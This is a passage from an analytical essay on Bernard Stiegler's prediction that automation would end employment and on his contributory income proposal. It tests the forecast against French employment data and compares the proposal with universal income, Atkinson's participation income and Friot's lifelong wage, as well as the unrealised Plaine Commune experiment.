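Seys's rule helps to explain why employment in France rose in the decade after 2015 even though the economy grew by only a little over 1 per cent a year. Employment could rise only because output per worker hardly did. Subsidised apprenticeships are part of the reason, since apprentices count as employees while they are still learning. If machines had been replacing people on a large scale, output per worker would have risen sharply.

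Some of the more specific predictions have also failed. Stiegler told Kyrou that within a few years there would be no drivers left in taxis or Uber cars. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but people still drive the taxis in Paris. Kyrou's main example of the factory of the future was Adidas's Speedfactory, which opened in Germany in 2016 and made running shoes with very few staff. Adidas closed it within four years, along with a similar factory in Atlanta.

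The most recent figures are weaker. In the third quarter of 2026, payroll employment was stable over the quarter but 0.3 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Insee's *Au troisième trimestre 2026, l'emploi salarié est stable sur le trimestre* (2026). The decline began earlier among private employers, who in the second quarter had fewer employees than a year before for the sixth quarter in a row, according to Insee's *In Q2 2026, payroll employment was virtually stable* (2026).

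AI may be contributing to this, and if so, it is affecting the young first. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Employers seem to be holding back on hiring, as the supermarkets did with cashiers. Young people in France also face a decline in apprenticeships, which Boursorama's *Le recul de l'apprentissage pèse sur l'emploi salarié* (2026) describes. This decline reduces private employment whatever the effect of AI.

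Stiegler was right that machines would take on more and more tasks, but he was too cautious about which ones. He expected them to take tasks that people had reduced to procedures. Language models now translate, write software and reason through medical cases, although nobody has ever written down a full procedure for any of these. The economist Axelle Arquié, who has examined 923 occupations with Aurélien Duthoit, says in Élucid's *L'IA menace déjà le travail et les diplômes* (2026) that AI has reached non-repetitive mental work, including parts of what doctors and lawyers do. She thinks people are still protected in work that involves physical presence, ambiguous negotiations or unforeseen situations.

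This makes Méda's argument from history less reassuring than it was in 2016. When machines took over some tasks in the past, people moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, and there may now be fewer of those. But knowing that machines can do more of today's tasks isn't enough to predict what people will want to pay other people for in ten years, and Stiegler's claim about new jobs remains unproven.

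His main deadline is still nine years away. He never says how few jobs would count as "minor" employment, but if it means half of today's roughly 27 million payroll jobs, France would have to lose more than 7 per cent of its remaining jobs every year to get there by the end of 2035. At the current rate of 0.3 per cent a year, it would lose less than 3 per cent by then. The rate could change quickly, however. Arquié says that AI hasn't yet affected the economy as a whole because employees mostly use chatbots on their own and keep the time they save. Once companies reorganise around AI agents that carry out whole tasks, she expects them to take those gains and employ fewer people. She cautiously puts a massive effect four to five years away, in about 2030 or 2031.

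## Contributory income, universal income and the lifelong wage

If machines take most jobs, people will need another source of income, and Stiegler thinks industry will need them to have one. He tells Kyrou that everyone must share in the time that automation saves, partly so that there are buyers for the goods it produces. He calls this a matter of economic rationality, not utopia. In its *Rapport d'activités 2017/2018* (2019), IRI compares the present with the period from 1910 to 1930, when Taylorism spread through industry. According to IRI, Roosevelt and Keynes responded with a system that distributed income through wage jobs, and that system is in danger once the jobs disappear.

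The money a company saves by replacing its staff can still be spent by its owners. Suppose a supermarket chain saves a million euros in cashiers' wages and pays it to its shareholders. The cashiers would have spent nearly all of it. If the shareholders spend or invest 700,000 euros and leave the rest idle, other businesses lose about 300,000 euros in sales. The loss of demand is real but smaller than the loss of wages, and its size depends on what owners do with their profits.

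In his preface to Kyrou's 2017 essay, Lecourt takes some comfort from the same reasoning, since the people who control the machines would gain little from a population too poor to buy anything. But the supermarket keeps the whole million and bears only a small share of the lost sales. No company has a reason to solve the problem alone, so a government would have to.

IRI fears that the system could become insolvent even if only 10 per cent of jobs disappear. France had about that much unemployment for years and its companies went on selling, partly because unemployment insurance and the RSA gave people without work money to spend. Ordinary redistribution therefore seems to be enough for job losses on that scale.

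This is a decent argument for redistribution, but it doesn't support Stiegler's version in particular. Higher wages, a shorter week at the same pay or a universal income would also create customers, whether or not those people cultivated their knowledge. Making the income conditional on cultivating knowledge would even reduce spending slightly, because anyone who failed the condition would have less to spend. Stiegler wants the condition because he fears that advertisers would otherwise capture people's free time, as he thinks they did with the 35-hour week.

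### How contributory income would work

Stiegler wants to extend the contributory income gradually to the whole population, starting with the young. Everyone would have a right to it from the age of 18. He gives no amount, but says it should free people from worrying about that evening's meal, the rent or the cost of raising children, so that they can develop their capacities. University students would renew the income by passing their exams. Others could learn in an association, a cooperative, a company or a public service, and would renew it by regularly applying what they had learned to shared projects.

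Stiegler models the contributory income on France's intermittent scheme for performers and technicians. According to IRI, the film industry started the scheme in 1936 because it hires people for one project at a time. In law it is only unemployment insurance, but an article published by Attac, an association that campaigns against the power of finance, argues that it in effect recognises work outside employment. A dancer, for example, still has to train between productions, and a cameraman has to learn to use new cameras.

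According to Stiegler, performers and technicians need 507 paid hours in ten months to qualify. Since August 2016, they have had twelve months to reach the same total.

Suppose a street mechanic in Saint-Denis, where IRI studied the trade, draws a contributory income while he learns to repair electric cars. Under the ten-month rule he needs 507 hours in paid projects, which takes 64 eight-hour days, or about a day and a half a week. He might work them at a cooperative garage that also trains teenagers. If he had twelve months, he would need little more than a day a week. If he stops at 63 days, he has 504 hours and, on a strict reading, loses the income because he is three hours short.

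IRI calls contributory income and intermittent employment an inseparable pair, and says that someone who alternates between them works full time. This is awkward for a proposal that begins with the death of employment, because people could renew their income only by finding a job. Stiegler could reply that far fewer jobs would be enough, since a full-time year in France is 1,607 hours and three people could share one post and all qualify. But there would still have to be some jobs, and somebody would have to pay for them.

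Funding the income is a bigger problem. In the years before the book, performers and technicians drew roughly a billion euros a year more in benefits than they and their employers paid in, and contributions from other employees covered the difference. If everyone joined such a scheme, there would be no other employees to cover it. IRI expects the organisations that join the local project to share the cost. A tax on profits from automation would fit the argument about unsold goods better, and could raise far more than the associations of a poor suburb could contribute.

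### Insecure contracts

Kyrou asks whether the scheme is the right one to extend, since it is precarious and could spread short contracts at the expense of permanent ones. Stiegler replies that short contracts and unemployment are already spreading, and that the scheme isn't the cause. He admits it is no panacea. Large broadcasters have abused it, and reforms in 2003 and 2014 made it less generous. He defends the combination of two principles, that people are free to develop their capacities as they wish and that they then owe society a return, which includes passing on what they know.

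His reply underestimates the problem, because most French employees still had permanent contracts to lose. The broadcasters' abuse shows how they could lose them. Some broadcasters kept the same technicians on successive short contracts for years and let the unemployment fund pay for the gaps. An income for everyone between contracts would let every employer in the country do the same. Stiegler's proposal needs some rule that makes employers pay for this, like the one France began applying in several sectors in 2022, under which companies contribute more if their former staff often end up unemployed.

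Manche adds that people would never know how much they would earn in a given month. She also notes that Stiegler sets no upper limit on work, so nothing protects people from exploiting themselves.

### Rivals or layers?

*Revenu universel (version académique)*, a scholarly introduction, defines universal income as a payment to each member of a political community, with no means test and no obligation in return. Stiegler didn't treat it as a rival to his contributory income, although the two look like opposites. He and Kyrou paired them in the title of their summer 2016 *Multitudes* article, "Le revenu contributif et le revenu universel". Kyrou, who cites the article in his 2017 essay, describes contributory income as one route among several, open to people who keep acquiring and passing on knowledge.

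That September, Ferreira (2016) reported in *For a "disruption, European style"* that Stiegler saw contributory income as conditional but compatible with a universal income. Manche finds the same position in Stiegler's other writings. Stiegler accepted that some people, whom he called "fragile characters", could not contribute in the way he wanted, so he also supported an unconditional minimum income. Everyone would receive this minimum, and those who met the conditions would receive contributory income on top of it. This is a better proposal than contributory income alone, because someone who misses the threshold would still receive the minimum.

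Kyrou gives priority to universal income. In *Les clés d'un nouveau modèle social*, Kyrou and Moulier Boutang (2017) argue for an unconditional income large enough to live on. They expect this security to help build a contributory society by giving work a new meaning. Stiegler doubted that security alone would lead people to contribute.

Kyrou's order would be expensive. In his essay he mentions an eventual income of 1,100 to 1,500 euros a month. France had about 52 million adults, so even the lower figure would have cost around 690 billion euros a year, or 30 per cent of national income, before subtracting the benefits it replaced and the tax that richer people would pay back. He concedes that France couldn't finance this in the very short term, even with the tax on money flows that *Multitudes* defends.

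The two men also differ over whether anyone can measure a contribution. In IRI's report, the institute's president, Olivier Landau, discusses thinkers such as Gorz and Moulier Boutang, who hold that wealth now comes from a shared intelligence. If so, nobody can work out what each person added, which is an argument for paying everyone. Landau prefers to alternate paid jobs with contributory income, which requires somebody to decide which jobs count. IRI would give a label to organisations that bring the area a lasting benefit and whose jobs draw on knowledge. Residents, companies and local institutions would settle the details together.

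One of IRI's examples is a mediator in social housing, who would connect tenants with the landlord, the authorities and the banks. Hardly anyone would refuse that job a label. A street cook who makes the same excellent dish every day is a harder case. Without a test for telling knowledge from mere skill, the decision could go either way, and a refusal could leave him unable to pay his rent. A committee of neighbours might judge him more kindly than an official would, but it might also favour its members' friends.

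Manche traces Stiegler's proposal partly to Gorz's earlier idea of a "second cheque", which would top up people's pay as working hours fell. Gorz later decided that a guaranteed income had to be unconditional, because paying for an activity turns it into a commodity. A mother who had to document her bedtime stories to keep her income, for example, would be reading them partly to meet the requirement. Stiegler was more afraid that companies would commodify her free time if her income had no conditions. Both dangers are plausible, and it would take an experiment to find out which is worse.

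### Participation income and the lifelong wage

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a simpler condition in 1996. His participation income would go to anyone who was working, looking for a job, studying, caring for a child or an elderly relative, or doing approved voluntary work. People too old, ill or disabled to do these things would also receive it. Recipients would not have to show that an activity develops them. The mother with the bedtime stories and the street cook would both qualify.

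Even this condition is hard to administer. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argued in 2007 that officials would either have to check what people did at home and in their associations, which is expensive and intrusive, or take their word for it, which makes the income nearly universal. The problem is worse for contributory income, because it is harder for an official to see whether someone is cultivating knowledge than whether she has a child. IRI probably relies on paid hours because they are easy to count, although they measure employment rather than work.

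Bernard Friot, a sociologist and economist who taught at Nanterre, proposes a wage for life. A seminar there on 7 March 2016, named after Stiegler and Kyrou's book, set his proposal against Stiegler's. Friot also wants to free work from employment, but his proposal doesn't depend on automation. Everyone would receive a wage from 18 until death, set by a personal qualification. In his usual example, it ranges from 1,500 to 6,000 euros a month. Instead of paying their own staff, companies would contribute to common funds that pay everyone. Friot sees the beginnings of this system in the French civil service, where the grade belongs to the official and not to the post, and in pensions, which he regards as a continued wage.

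From Friot's point of view, a contributory income makes people keep proving that they have been useful in order to recharge their account. Under his own plan, a jury would still decide who moves up a grade, but a candidate who failed would keep her current wage. He also calls for an end to ownership for profit, a demand that Stiegler avoids. This gives him an answer to who pays, but it also means that his plan can't start in one suburb with a telephone company's help.

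### The French argument of 2016 and 2017

Stiegler's proposal was part of a wider debate on basic income. In its January 2016 report on work, the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy, recommended studying the idea. In October a Senate group set up on the Socialists' initiative published a report recommending local trials.

Benoît Hamon then made universal income the best-known promise of his presidential campaign. According to a dossier on Démosphère Rennes, he planned to begin in 2018 by raising the RSA from 535 to 600 euros a month, paying it automatically, and giving the same sum to everyone aged 18 to 25. He put the cost of this stage at 35 billion euros. A citizens' conference would then have worked out how to extend and finance the income. Like Stiegler, he started with the young, but he didn't require them to renew their right to the income.

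Kyrou and Moulier Boutang, both editors of *Multitudes*, credit an article in *Le Monde* with moving the idea to the centre of the campaign. Ten researchers signed it, including Méda, who supported a form of universal income despite her doubts about the end of work. Kyrou and Moulier Boutang warned that some forms of basic income are not worth having. Hamon narrowed his plan during the campaign and won just over 6 per cent of the vote, and the idea lost its place in national politics.

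### Plaine Commune

Stiegler had meanwhile found a place to try his own version: Plaine Commune, a group of towns in Seine-Saint-Denis, just north of Paris, with more than 400,000 inhabitants and a great deal of poverty. He told Kyrou in December 2015 that a trial there should begin soon. In May 2016 the economy ministry and two secretaries of state commissioned Plaine Commune, IRI, Ars Industrialis and a local research centre to prepare an experiment in the contributory economy with the companies Orange and Dassault Systèmes. The partners planned for it to last ten years.

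They began with research. IRI describes a chair created in November 2016, a year of fieldwork in 2017, and workshops on subjects such as care and food, automation, digital city planning and finance. The researchers looked at street cooking, street car repair, caretakers and shared housing. One line of research led to a "contributory clinic" at a child health centre in Saint-Denis, where parents, nurses and researchers studied together how screens affect small children. Kyrou wrote in March 2017 that the experiment had been running since the start of the year, but only the research had begun by then, not the income.

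In its report for 2017 and 2018, IRI still describes the contributory income as a plan. It wanted to test the income on the large building projects of the following six years, including the Olympic village and the new metro stations, which together would bring in between 7 and 10 billion euros of investment. Residents would have learned to use the digital models that architects and builders now work with, then taken intermittent jobs on the projects. The idea was sensible because the jobs and the money were already there. The Olympics were held in 2024, but there seems to be no public record of anyone receiving a contributory income, before or after Stiegler's death in August 2020.

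His collaborators went on publishing. The English edition of *Bifurquer*, *Bifurcate* (2022), again calls for an economy based on a contributory income "no longer tied to employment", which is hard to reconcile with IRI's inseparable pair. The clinic and the workshops suggest that people will come and learn together without being paid. The experiment was also meant to show whether an income would bring in those who can't afford to come, how many would lose it at the first renewal, and whether the labels would be fair, but nobody found out.

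### Capitalism and the "end of work"

Manche sees Plaine Commune as evidence of what is wrong with the whole project. She says that its first steps aimed to make residents more employable, and that Orange and Dassault helped pay for research posts in return for guaranteed markets. In her view, Stiegler fights the loss of knowledge but leaves capitalism in place. He wants to replace a bad capitalism with a good one and hopes, like the Italian and French Marxists who influenced him, that new technology will let something better develop within the old system. She thinks this leaves out the question of who owns the machines and takes the profit.

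Stiegler could answer that a change of owner doesn't give workers their knowledge back. Lenin admired Taylor's methods, and Soviet factories, which had no shareholders, used them too. So proletarianisation in Stiegler's sense is a separate problem from ownership, and a revolution could leave it unsolved. He could add that the intermittent scheme developed under capitalism and has funded a lot of theatre.

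But Manche's objection does more damage to Stiegler's economics than to his philosophy. The argument about unsold goods assumes that the gains from automation go to owners who don't spend them, so a contributory income has to take some of that money back. Stiegler relies on persuading companies that this is in their long-term interest, but, as in the supermarket example, each company does better if the others pay.

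Economists around Attac have a different objection. In the editorial *Travail et revenu sont dans un bateau…*, Tosti and Harribey (2016) argue that income depends on work, so if work disappears, income does too. They apply this to both universal income and the lifelong wage, whose supporters, they think, imagine wealth that comes from nowhere. A review on Attac's website criticises the sociologist Raphaël Liogier for combining a fashionable story about the end of work with a basic income on which the self-employed would survive. LCR-La Gauche's *Le monde merveilleux du revenu universel* makes the political argument that people who declare full employment impossible have given up the right to a job, when they could be fighting for shorter hours.

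The Attac economists are right that every income comes out of what people and machines are producing now. But the same is true of pensions, so the objection depends on how many people would stop working. Stiegler's condition helps him here, because people on a contributory income would still spend nearly a third of a full working year in paid jobs. The economists' objection to the forecast that jobs will disappear is stronger. French employment rose in the decade after 2015, so a case for a new income that rested only on the disappearance of jobs would have failed.

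Supporters of basic income have a justification that doesn't depend on whether machines destroy jobs. In a reply to Harribey on revenudebase.info, one of them describes the income as everyone's share in an industrial and intellectual inheritance that makes all of us more productive. This fits Stiegler's philosophy well, since he argued throughout his career that tools store what earlier people knew. If a robot contains the knowledge of thousands of dead engineers and mechanics, its output belongs partly to everyone, as their heirs. But heirs don't have to requalify every ten months, so this is a better argument for the unconditional floor than for the contributory income on top of it.
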